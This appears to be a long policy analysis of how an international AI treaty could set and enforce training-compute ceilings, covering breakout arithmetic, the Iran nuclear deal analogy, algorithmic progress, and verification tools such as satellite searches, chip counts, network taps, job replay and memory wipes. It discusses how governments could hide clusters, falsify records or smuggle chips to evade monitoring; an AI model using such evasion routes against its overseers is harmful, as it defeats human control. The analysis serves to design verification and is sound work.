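A treaty can survive some secret training above the ceiling, provided that the training can't produce whatever the treaty exists to prevent. Let D be the compute a cheat can use without anyone noticing. Let C be the ceiling, and let N(C) be the compute it takes to reach a forbidden capability, such as doing AI research without human help, when other developers may legally train up to C. The condition is

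D × safety margin ≤ N(C)

With a margin of ten, a cheat could secretly perform at most a tenth of the training it needs.

The ceiling matters only through its effect on N. When developers may train larger models, their methods spread through publications and departing staff, a cheat can train on their models' outputs, and thieves have better weights to steal. These all make the forbidden capability easier to reach, so N falls as C rises. If monitoring is poor, D is large, and governments have to keep N high by keeping the ceiling low. If monitors learn to find smaller clusters, D falls, and governments can let N fall too.

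On this reasoning, a low ceiling is supposed to bind honest parties, because their progress would help a cheater. The ceiling is therefore useful even if nobody enforces it inside a hidden cluster, which also answers the complaint that it binds only honest parties.

To take an example, suppose D is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the margin is ten, and N is 3 × 10^27 under a ceiling of 10^24. The condition just holds. Monitors then become able to find clusters of 1,000 H100s, which cuts D to 3 × 10^25, so N may safely fall to 3 × 10^26. How far the ceiling can rise before N falls that far depends on how sensitive N is to it. A simple way to express this is

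N(C) = N₀ × (C₀ / C)^a

where N₀ is the compute required under the original ceiling C₀, and a measures the sensitivity. A tenfold cut in D then permits the ceiling to rise by a factor of 10^(1/a).

| a | Fall in N when the ceiling rises tenfold | Permitted rise in the ceiling when D falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 100 times |
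| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 100,000 times |

So a rule that multiplies the ceiling by ten whenever monitors can find clusters a tenth as big assumes that a is 1, which there is no particular reason to expect. If a is close to zero, the permitted increases become absurdly large. In that case the ceiling has almost no effect on what a cheat can do, and governments should choose it on other grounds.

The relevant D is the total computation that all hidden clusters perform before somebody finds them, since a government that can hide one cluster may be able to hide several. If monitors never find the 10,000 chips, that cluster alone will have performed about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP after five years.

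Legal training can help a cheat in several ways, and some probably depend on the ceiling more than others. A thief who steals a model and continues training it saves roughly the operations already used to train it. If the forbidden capability takes 10^27 FLOP from scratch, stealing a model trained with 10^24 FLOP saves 0.1% of that, while stealing one trained with 5 × 10^26 saves half. On this crude accounting, theft helps a cheat little until the ceiling gets near the dangerous level.

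Methods could matter much earlier. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals would need less compute, or less time, if they had that information. A cheat may also be able to use permitted models for some of its research, and larger permitted models would presumably do that research better.

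### Breakout time

If a government openly leaves the agreement and trains on its declared chips, the others have to detect the breach and stop the training before it finishes. If F is the compute for the forbidden run, r is the useful operations per second of each chip, and T is the time that detection and response take together, then the permitted number of chips K has to satisfy

K ≤ F / (r × T)

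If the forbidden run takes 10^27 FLOP and T is 90 days, each side can have about 129,000 chips that perform 10^15 useful operations per second. Cutting T to 30 days raises the number to about 386,000.

This is a limit on chips, but it can be turned into a ceiling on single runs, because a government that breaks out can start from the largest model it has legally trained. If that model saves it C operations, the condition becomes

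C ≤ F − K × r × T

With 129,000 chips and a delay of 90 days, the chips alone use up the whole allowance, so no head start is safe. Cutting the delay to 30 days would allow a ceiling of about 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP. In this case, better monitoring justifies larger runs only if it shortens the delay.

Faster detection shortens only part of the delay between a breach and the response. If inspectors notice a breach in five days and governments take another 85 to agree on a response, instant detection would raise the permitted number of chips by only 6%. A standing agreement on who switches off the power might allow a much larger increase by shortening the 85 days.

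Finding smaller clusters matters for breakout too, because a cheat can combine the two routes. It could train in secret for a year on 10,000 hidden H100s, then copy the unfinished model to its declared chips and expel the inspectors. To leave 90 days for detection and response, the treaty would have to cut the declared chips from 129,000 to about 78,000. If monitors could find any cluster of 1,000 or more chips, the treaty could allow about 124,000. Perfect detection of hidden clusters would add only another 5,000, and any larger increase would require a faster response.

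### How the Iran deal used breakout time

The nuclear deal that Iran signed with the United States and five other powers in 2015 relied on the same arithmetic. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which concentrates the isotope that bombs need. The time needed to produce enough for one weapon depends on the centrifuges and on how much partly enriched uranium they start with. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains that the deal limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which would put it at least 12 months away from having enough material for a bomb. Before the deal, according to the Obama White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, Iran had nearly 20,000 centrifuges and was two to three months away.

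The limit on centrifuges is like a limit on AI chips, and the limit on uranium is like a ceiling on AI training because it restricts the head start.

The negotiators wanted a year so that other governments would have time to act. Iran Watch's *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* quotes Gary Samore, a former White House official, who thought a year's notice would leave more than enough time to destroy the facility. John Kerry, the Secretary of State, called a year the minimum that "gives us the opportunity to respond." Colin Kahl, in a paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, had defined a breakout capability as the point at which Iran could produce the material "so quickly or so secretly" that nobody could detect it and respond in time. The two dangers in his definition, speed and secrecy, are also the ones an AI ceiling has to deal with.

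A year was generous by some standards. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* assumed that Iran would have a weapons capability only if its breakout time was about four weeks or less. But *The Iran Time Bomb*, a column reposted by the Bahraini think tank Derasat, argued that even a year might be too short, because officials would first have to validate any sign of a violation through a bureaucratic process.

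Dismantled equipment was another complication. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, Iran could plausibly reinstall all its removed centrifuges within 45 days. The problem would be worse for an AI treaty that counted only running chips. A million switched-off H100s in a declared data centre could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 12 days once their owner turned them back on. The breakout calculation has to include every chip that a government could restart within the response time.

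The deal's one-year figure covered only declared facilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) points out that the figure therefore didn't fully measure Iran's potential to make weapons, and that American officials had thought Iran more likely to use secret sites. The deal addressed those sites separately, by giving inspectors the right to visit undeclared locations. An AI treaty would similarly have to satisfy both the breakout condition and the condition on secret training.

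The deal is an incomplete precedent for the rule. Negotiators used the time needed for detection and response to decide how much capacity was safe, but they scheduled the limits to start expiring in January 2026, regardless of how good the monitoring was by then. They also never saw how this would have worked, because President Trump ended American participation in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits the next year.

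### How fast N falls by itself

Algorithmic progress lowers both N and F every year, so the ceiling can stay where it is only if monitoring keeps improving.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of this decline. Most tests of AI models become too easy within a year or two, which makes models from different years hard to compare. The team therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They then assumed that

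capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much a model gains from more compute and b reflects the quality of its methods and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that the same developer had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

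e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The central figure is uncertain because k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The families give different values of k, so Ho and colleagues report a range from no decline to a fiftyfold one. Even so, the results suggest that much progress would continue if the ceiling were frozen. Frontier models were improving by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 units of that would have continued with training compute held constant.

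MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher estimates. It looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less compute than any earlier model, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. These estimates apply to catching up with a capability another developer has already reached, which is close to a cheat's position if the permitted frontier is far ahead. They are less suitable for a forbidden capability that nobody has reached yet.

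The next table shows what these rates require of monitors who can find clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents today, if governments want to keep the same ceiling and margin.

| Yearly fall in N | Smallest cluster they must find after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 |
| 6 times | 1,700 | 280 | 46 |
| 16 times | 630 | 39 | 2 |
| 60 times | 170 | 3 | less than 1 |

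Even at the slowest rate, which is the older estimate that Scher and colleagues use, monitoring has to expand over time or cover a great deal of compute from the start, as Scher and Thiergart conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At the sixfold rate, monitors would have to be able to find groups of 16 chips within about three and a half years. At MIRI's rates, they would soon have no realistic chance of finding the groups they need to find.

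The breakout condition becomes harder to meet just as quickly. If F falls sixfold in a year, the limit drops from 129,000 chips to about 21,000, and owners would have to give up five of every six. Alternatively, governments could keep the limit at 129,000 by cutting the time for detection and response from 90 days to 15, and to two and a half days a year later.

A treaty that restricted research might slow this down, though Koopmanschap and Barten list by how much as a question for future work. Without such restrictions, the decline could easily be faster now than in the data from 2023 to 2025. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Some of that progress comes after the first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions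 of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because the later versions had better reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has already changed its policy advice for this reason. When it supported California's SB 53, it called the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). There would be the same pressure to lower a treaty's ceiling.

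Even without further progress, the 10,000 hidden H100s could match the training compute of most of the Claude models of 2026 in under four months. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, says that how bad this is depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He estimates that the new methods of 2026 reduce the requirement about threefold, so if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, an equally capable model would now take about 10^26. There may still be a margin to protect if the capability the treaty forbids is well beyond Fable's. Otherwise, D already exceeds N, and no ceiling on legal training can fix that.

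### Lowering the ceiling later

If monitoring fails to keep up, governments could in principle lower the ceiling to restore the margin. But cuts are nearly useless when the sensitivity a is low, which is also when generous increases would be allowed. With N falling sixfold a year, the ceiling would have to fall each year by a factor of 6^(1/a), which is 6 if a is 1, 36 if a is 0.5, and almost 8,000 if a is 0.2.

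Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that a cut returns the world to its earlier state. Developers would still know the methods they had learned from larger runs, and copies of the models would still exist. N depends more on the highest ceiling so far than on the current one. MIRI warns that a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain once it exists, but training that produces nothing dangerous is also hard to reverse.

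Iran's enrichment programme is a useful comparison because the same limits on equipment gave less protection after Iran had learned more. After 2019 Iran operated more advanced centrifuges than the deal allowed, which the Arms Control Association (2024) says led to "irreversible knowledge gains." State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that returning to the deal's limits would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but still to less than a year.

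Monitoring, by contrast, can get worse suddenly. International inspectors left Iran after the American and Israeli airstrikes of June 2025. In the earlier example with a equal to 1, governments raise the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP because monitors can find clusters of 1,000 H100s, and N falls to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If one side then expels the inspectors, clusters of 10,000 H100s can stay hidden again, and a cheat could perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is all it needs. If the ceiling had stayed at 10^24, the cheat would need ten times as much compute as it could perform in a year.

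A monitoring gain that depends on the other side's cooperation is a weaker reason to raise the ceiling than one that doesn't, such as a better satellite. The margin also has to cover future years. If N falls sixfold a year and detection doesn't improve, a tenfold margin is gone in about 15 months.

### The ceiling also has to be safe for honest developers

The two conditions so far concern governments that break the rules. If governments relied on them alone, the rule could produce a ridiculous result.

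In the example with a equal to 1, suppose monitoring improves a second time and can find clusters of 100 H100s. D falls to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, N may fall to 3 × 10^25, and the condition on secret training allows a ceiling of 10^26. But that ceiling is more than three times the compute required for the capability the treaty was supposed to prevent, so any company could legally train a model with that capability.

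Legal runs therefore need a margin of their own:

C × safety margin ≤ N(C)

With the same margin of ten, this stops the ceiling at about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The first improvement in detection justifies raising the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^25, and the second justifies a small further increase. Finding even smaller clusters doesn't justify raising it again. More generally, if the same capability is equally dangerous whoever has it, better detection of hidden clusters can justify a higher ceiling only while a cheat could secretly do more training than the treaty allows. That is clearly the case today for a ceiling of 10^24 and clusters of 10,000 chips, but it wouldn't be for a ceiling of 10^27.

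The defensible ceiling is the lower of two limits, the level of training that monitoring can support and the level that compliant developers can safely carry out. The monitoring limit is the stricter of the conditions on secret training and breakout. MIRI's ceiling is an attempt to set the safety limit, so anyone who accepts it has no reason to raise it when monitors can find smaller clusters.

If safety research enabled honest developers to train very capable models safely, the ceiling could rise for them, but a developer rushing to cheat might skip the safe methods. The limits of monitoring would then be the main constraint on the ceiling, and tying the ceiling explicitly to monitoring would make more sense than it does now.

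### Measuring how much N depends on the ceiling

Nobody seems to have measured a, although the case for raising the ceiling when detection improves depends on it. Some of the work needed to measure it would be fairly cheap.

To test how much a cheat gains from other models' outputs, researchers could train three models in the same way with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, then use each one's outputs to help train new models. They would record how much compute the new models needed to reach a fixed score that none of the original three could reach, since a cheat wants a model more capable than the legal ones. If each tenfold increase in the original model's training compute halved the compute a new model needed, a would be about 0.3 for this route, and a tenfold improvement in detection would permit the ceiling to rise about two-thousandfold. That would suggest that distillation is a poor reason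 for tying the ceiling to detection.

The existing estimates give some evidence about this, though it is hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and found a sixfold yearly decline. MIRI looked for the most compute-efficient models, some of which probably learned from stronger ones, and found a yearly decline of at least sixteenfold. Help from frontier models may explain part of the difference. But MIRI also used different tests and counted improvements from post-training, so separating these effects would require a new analysis that measures distilled and undistilled models on the same scale.

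How much a higher ceiling would speed up the discovery of new methods depends mainly on how large a run is needed to discover them. AI companies could report the largest experiment that each of their most important improvements of the past few years required. If nearly all of these improvements worked clearly in runs below 10^23 FLOP, raising the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^26 would do little to speed up the discovery of similar ones. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse, but they could give the answers to an auditor who published only the sizes of the experiments.

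Some methods seem to depend on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites research that found that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design grows as models get larger. A low ceiling might prevent people from noticing a method like that, but the method might also be less useful to a cheat with a small cluster. To measure how much the gains depend on scale, researchers could retrain models of several sizes with the methods of 2022, 2024 and 2026 and compare the savings. Ho and colleagues say that the decline might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they didn't have enough data to test this and assumed the rate was the same.

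The effect of AI on research is harder to measure. A controlled trial could give similar teams models trained with different amounts of compute and compare how quickly each team improves a small training run. METR's experience is discouraging, though. Its researchers had access to Anthropic's confidential evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and they and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain.

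Governments could also learn from the first increase in the ceiling by watching whether small training runs then improve faster. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. A correct alarm would come after developers had trained the larger models, so governments that want to learn this way should start with an increase much smaller than tenfold.

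## What monitoring can detect now, and what ceiling that supports

The claim that satellites reliably find clusters of 10,000 H100s comes from a test of a single classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four that drew less. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the classifier's detection limit could be anywhere between about 3,200 and 10,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies may do better, with sharper images and other sources. But the 10,000 figure is for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

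Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into three problems: keeping declared chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. For each, they look for the enforcement breaking point, below which the available measures stop working. The first two problems have a last resort that works whatever the size of the violation, since inspectors can cut the power to a declared data centre and governments can halt the few factories that make AI chips, but there is no equivalent for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs.

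Their ranking covers only technical feasibility. Governments might refuse to halt chip production long before this became technically difficult, and the analysis leaves out how two rivals would check each other's enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on the search, because progress on the other two problems may be easier. This counts against a rule that raises the ceiling only when monitors can find smaller clusters, since such a rule would push effort towards the search, the hardest of the three problems.

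### Searching for buildings

In satellite images, a large data centre is recognisable mainly by its cooling equipment, which looks more ordinary at smaller sites. The estimates in the last column of the table are from 2023 and probably undercount Chinese sites.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power (MW) | What is visible from above | Known data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
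| 1,000 | 1 | Air-cooled equipment that many commercial buildings have | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Inspectors could plausibly visit every known data centre above 10 MW. Visiting every one above 0.1 MW would be a huge job and would still miss clusters in buildings that nobody has labelled as data centres.

Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But many factories also draw nearly constant power, as do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified. Monitors also need a utility's cooperation to see its records and permission to fly aircraft over a site, but they can use satellites without either.

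Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, to show how much public sources reveal. Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The other 85% aren't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm publicly. It traced far more chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that have them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

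Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They can't rule out that a government could actively conceal a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies seems to have tested this.

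### Counting chips from the factory

Searching for buildings gets harder when a cheater splits its chips among several sites, because monitors have to find every site, but splitting them doesn't hide a shortfall from a chip count. If a factory made 100,000 chips and inspectors can find only 90,000, 10,000 are missing regardless of how the owner has spread them.

Counting also involves far fewer places. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins an AI chip to its memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Inspectors at these companies could compare the number of memory units sold with the number of chips declared, so anyone cheating would have to falsify several sets of records consistently. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret chip factory infeasible today, but expect one to become feasible if much simpler chips are enough for a violation. Even then, the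 factory would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

A small percentage error in a count can still be a lot of chips. An inventory of 20.2 million chips that is 99% accurate leaves room for 202,000 missing ones. To be sure that fewer than 10,000 were missing, inspectors would need to account for more than 99.95%. They would also have to allow for chips that failed or were scrapped without good records. Satellites and counts therefore work better together, since satellites limit the size of any one hidden site and the count limits the total number of chips across all of them.

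Current controls are far less accurate than that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The low end is fairly solid, because indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. The smuggling has continued since. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia.

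These losses happened under American export controls, which the Chinese government had no reason to help enforce. A treaty that both governments wanted would probably lose fewer new chips, but it would still begin with hundreds of thousands of existing chips whose sales records are wrong. Many of these may be in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors would soon find them. But owners might be slow to declare smuggled chips if doing so exposed their suppliers, so a treaty might need an amnesty.

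### How much Plan A expects to miss

AI Futures Project has published the most specific estimates of how much compute would escape an agreement. It assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the policies in Plan A. Under those assumptions, it gives an 80% chance that China could start the deal with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute hidden, without the United States having unambiguous evidence of a violation. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario by Larsen and colleagues.

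The scenario's covert project of 500,000 is towards the low end of this range and a third of the group's median estimate of 1.5 million. The median doesn't yet allow for the chance that somebody detects the project.

Astral Codex Ten gives a more confident version, in which at least 98.5% of China's chips end up in sites that American auditors can inspect. It gives three reasons: the two governments can control the supply of new chips, inspectors can trace most existing chips through customer records, and the biggest data centres are too large to hide. These are reasonable grounds for expecting inspectors to find most chips, but they don't show that the missing share will be 1.5% rather than 5%.

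The two estimates also use different totals. If China owned a tenth of the 200 million chips, 1.5% of its chips would be 300,000. The top of AI Futures Project's range, 2.8 million, would be 14% of China's chips. Even the 500,000 in the scenario would be 2.5%, above the 1.5% that the 98.5% figure implies. A negotiator who relied on the simpler version could underestimate the size of a covert Chinese project several times over.

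A project with 500,000 H100s could reach even the highest proposed ceiling, 10^27 FLOP, in 23 days, so Plan A relies on such a project being too slow to matter. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5% of China's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave China a decisive advantage. The project would presumably need less time if it obtained better algorithms from elsewhere or really had 14% of the chips.

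### Recording work at declared sites and replaying some of it

For declared sites, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes recording everything and checking a random sample afterwards.

The recording uses network taps, which are devices on the data cables. A tap turns each piece of data into a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if the data did. Inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to put the matching data into a sealed facility. Computers there check the data against the hashes and rerun the computation. They report only the answer to a question both governments agreed on in advance, for example whether an approved model produced a particular response. The operator can't substitute innocent data at this stage, because its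 hash wouldn't match.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for a tap at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. The design doesn't require either government to trust the other's chips. A simple optical splitter shows the operator everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that they get only hashes. Nobody had built the device when the paper was written in April 2026, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months with fairly cheap parts.

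This tap is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building. It wouldn't directly stop the work, so an operator could still train a model and keep it inside. Cankaya and colleagues suggest further taps on the internal network, which could record the numbers that chips exchange while they compute.

Replaying even a small sample of jobs can catch a lot of cheating. Suppose a site sets aside 1% of its compute for replay, and repeating a job takes ten times as much compute as the original run. Inspectors can then repeat one job in a thousand. If the operator falsified 1,000 records, inspectors have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. With 5,000 false records, the chance is 99.3%.

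How much training this could hide depends on the size of a job. A model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token, or fragment of text. A job of a million tokens therefore takes

2 × 10^11 × 10^6 = 2 × 10^17 FLOP

and 5,000 such jobs take 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of MIRI's proposed ceiling. If the rules allow much larger jobs, a few false records could hide much more. The sample also contains only work that left a record. Inspectors need some other way to establish that the chips weren't doing anything else in the meantime.

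A replay has to give the same result as the original run, and AI software often doesn't, because chips may add up the same numbers in a different order. Engineers can prevent this, and Thinking Machines, an American AI company, puts the slowdown at about 5%. But every part of the software has to give reproducible results, and an update to any part can break that reproducibility.

Mismatches will therefore sometimes happen at honest sites. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of jobs a day, so even a false alarm rate of one in a million would mean several accusations daily. Dismissing these mismatches as faults could let a cheat hide among them, but treating each one as a violation would soon end the agreement. Cankaya wants tests to show which false alarms are common, and wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating mismatches.

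The sealed facility could also leak, since somebody has to supply computers that will handle one side's secrets. Cankaya prefers to isolate these computers physically. The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation happened as claimed without revealing anything about the private data in it. Cankaya would switch to these proofs if they became practical, but producing one for a language model can currently take more than a million times as long as running the model.

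That may be more feasible than it sounds, because an operator would have to prove only a random sample of tokens. If proving a token takes a million times the compute of producing it, an operator using 0.1% of a site's compute could prove one token in a billion. A dishonest operator might then produce about a billion false tokens before being caught, which is only a few gigabytes of text. But each proof may also have to cover all the preceding text that the model read. With 10,000 tokens of earlier text, this could multiply the compute per proof by another 10,000 and raise the number of false tokens produced before detection to about ten trillion. Researchers disagree about whether the extra work is necessary.

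### Limiting data and wiping memory

Other methods make training slow without examining what the chips compute. One is to limit the traffic between racks of chips, which exchange updates to the model throughout training. Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes per second for each rack. An update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, then takes

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 10^5 seconds

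or about 28 hours. If racks normally exchange an update every ten seconds, this kind of training becomes 10,000 times slower.

The real protection is probably much smaller, because some training methods exchange far less data. By a rough calculation, they could reduce the slowdown to about tenfold. Nobody seems to have tested them publicly across the thousands of racks in a frontier data centre, so the figure could be much higher or lower. A limit that suits text services would also be too strict for services that generate video, so inspectors would have to decide which sites deserve an exception.

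Memory wipes would make slow training harder still. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how an operator could prove that a wipe happened. Inspectors send the machine a starting number, which it uses to calculate enough further numbers to fill its memory. They then ask for the contents of random locations and allow too little time to recalculate them. A machine that answers correctly must have stored those numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

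The time limit, which Amodo Design set at a thousandth of a second, is the important part. Its test processor could do about 40,900 steps of the calculation in that time, so Amodo Design used only numbers that would take at least 65,536 steps to recreate.

Amodo Design first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and erased more than 1,900 megabytes of its two gigabytes of working memory. It then measured the speed on a server with H200 chips. Scaled up to one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, the results imply 43 minutes for everything except the disks. (An earlier version of the results left out part of the security requirement, and this figure includes the correction.)

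Disks are much slower to fill. Filling a one-terabyte drive took about 1 hour 35 minutes, because its speed dropped sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would need about 24 hours. The well-known 24-hour figure is therefore extrapolated from one drive, and nobody has reported wiping a complete AI server. Writing to several drives at once might cut the time a lot. Amodo Design is also considering data centres that keep their disks away from the chips.

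A daily wipe would take up 3% of the chips' time if it lasted 43 minutes, and all of it if it lasted 24 hours. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* called for a wipe every few minutes, which is impossible at either speed, but a daily wipe could still be useful if combined with a limit on the data entering each rack. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack can take in 864 gigabytes a day, slightly less than one full copy of the trillion-parameter model. An operator would have trouble training a large model if every rack's progress were erased before the rack could receive a complete update.

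A wipe will always leave some memory uncleared, because the machine needs its basic software during the wipe and network switches have memory of their own. Amodo Design thinks it can get the unwiped part of a server below about one gigabyte, too little to hold a frontier model, but hasn't yet done so.

Most of this equipment is at an early stage. Amodo Design describes a research field still developing the basic components and pilots. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology in Plan A could be ready in one to two years. Its author has recommended grants to organisations building it, so he knows the work well but also has some incentive to be optimistic.

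### No training, or training below a ceiling

Inspectors can already switch off a site, which shows that nobody is training there. Data limits and frequent wipes also work for a complete halt, but they don't measure how much training took place.

Replay could support a ceiling. The company would save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training from one copy to the next with the declared code and data, and check that the results matched. Multiplying the number of training steps by the operations in each step gives the total FLOP. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^24 FLOP would take only 10^22 FLOP. The chain of copies has to start from a model that inspectors already know about, and they still need evidence that the other chips at the site weren't training something else. Koopmanschap and Barten regard protocols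 of this kind as promising but unfinished. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle make the same checks without showing anybody the data, but they would take far more computation.

A cruder check might work sooner. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of 1,000 H100s, cut the connections between them, and wipe each group before it had time to reach the ceiling. At their full peak speed in 8-bit numbers, 1,000 H100s need

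10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 5.05 × 10^5 seconds

or just under six days, to perform 10^24 FLOP. If a wipe really takes 24 hours, the chips would lose about 15% of their time, and with a 43-minute wipe they would lose 0.5%. Under a ceiling of 10^25, the groups could run for 58 days between wipes, and even the slow wipe would cost less than 2%.

This method doesn't require inspectors to understand what the chips are doing. Companies could train small models inside a group and serve customers as usual. The method depends on the taps, because an operator that smuggled a half-trained model out before the wipe could reload it afterwards and continue training. Companies permitted to do larger runs would need a different arrangement.

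### The ceilings that these methods support

The next table gives the lowest ceiling each method could enforce. For hidden chips, that ceiling is the amount of training they could do in a year, assuming each performs 10^15 useful operations per second. Many supporters of the rule would set the ceiling lower, since legal training may also help someone who is cheating.

| Monitoring | Lowest enforceable ceiling (FLOP) | Measured or estimated |
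|---|---|---|
| Satellites, if nobody hides the site (10,000 H100s) | 3 × 10^26 | Size measured with one classifier on a small sample |
| All current searches, if a government hides the site (up to 100,000 H100s) | 3 × 10^27 | Estimated |
| Tracing chips to their owners (about a million missing) | 3 × 10^28 | Estimated from a partial count |
| Plan A's full regime in 2029 (200,000 to 2.8 million hidden) | 6 × 10^27 to 9 × 10^28 | Estimated |
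| Finding every group of more than 16 H100s | 5 × 10^23 | No known method |
| Switching off a declared site | No training at that site | Possible now |
| Slowing training a thousandfold at a declared site with a million H100s | 3 × 10^25 | Untested target |
| Isolating and wiping groups of 1,000 H100s at declared sites | 10^24 | Estimated, with wipe times scaled up from small tests |
| Replaying part of a declared training run | Any level, in principle | Untested at frontier scale |

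The methods for monitoring declared sites could support a ceiling as low as 10^24 FLOP if they work as their designers hope. A treaty also needs a way to find hidden chips, and the search for them can't support a ceiling that low. The sites that satellites are known to find are about 600 times larger than the limit of 16 H100s restated in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

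If no government hides a site, today's monitoring is good enough to enforce the two proposed ceilings of 10^27 FLOP, but not those of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If a government may be hiding 100,000 chips, the lowest enforceable ceiling is about six times the compute of the largest training runs of 2025, and none of the four proposals could be enforced.

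## How a gain in monitoring could be certified

If inspectors search a country for a year and find no hidden clusters, there may be none to find, or the search may be poor. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is hiding a cluster. If the search would find nine in ten hidden clusters, an empty result should lower that estimate to about 2%. If it would find only three in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 15%. So the government has to know how good the search is before it can learn much from an empty result. The direct way to find out is to have the inspectors look for clusters whose locations somebody already knows.

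### A blind test

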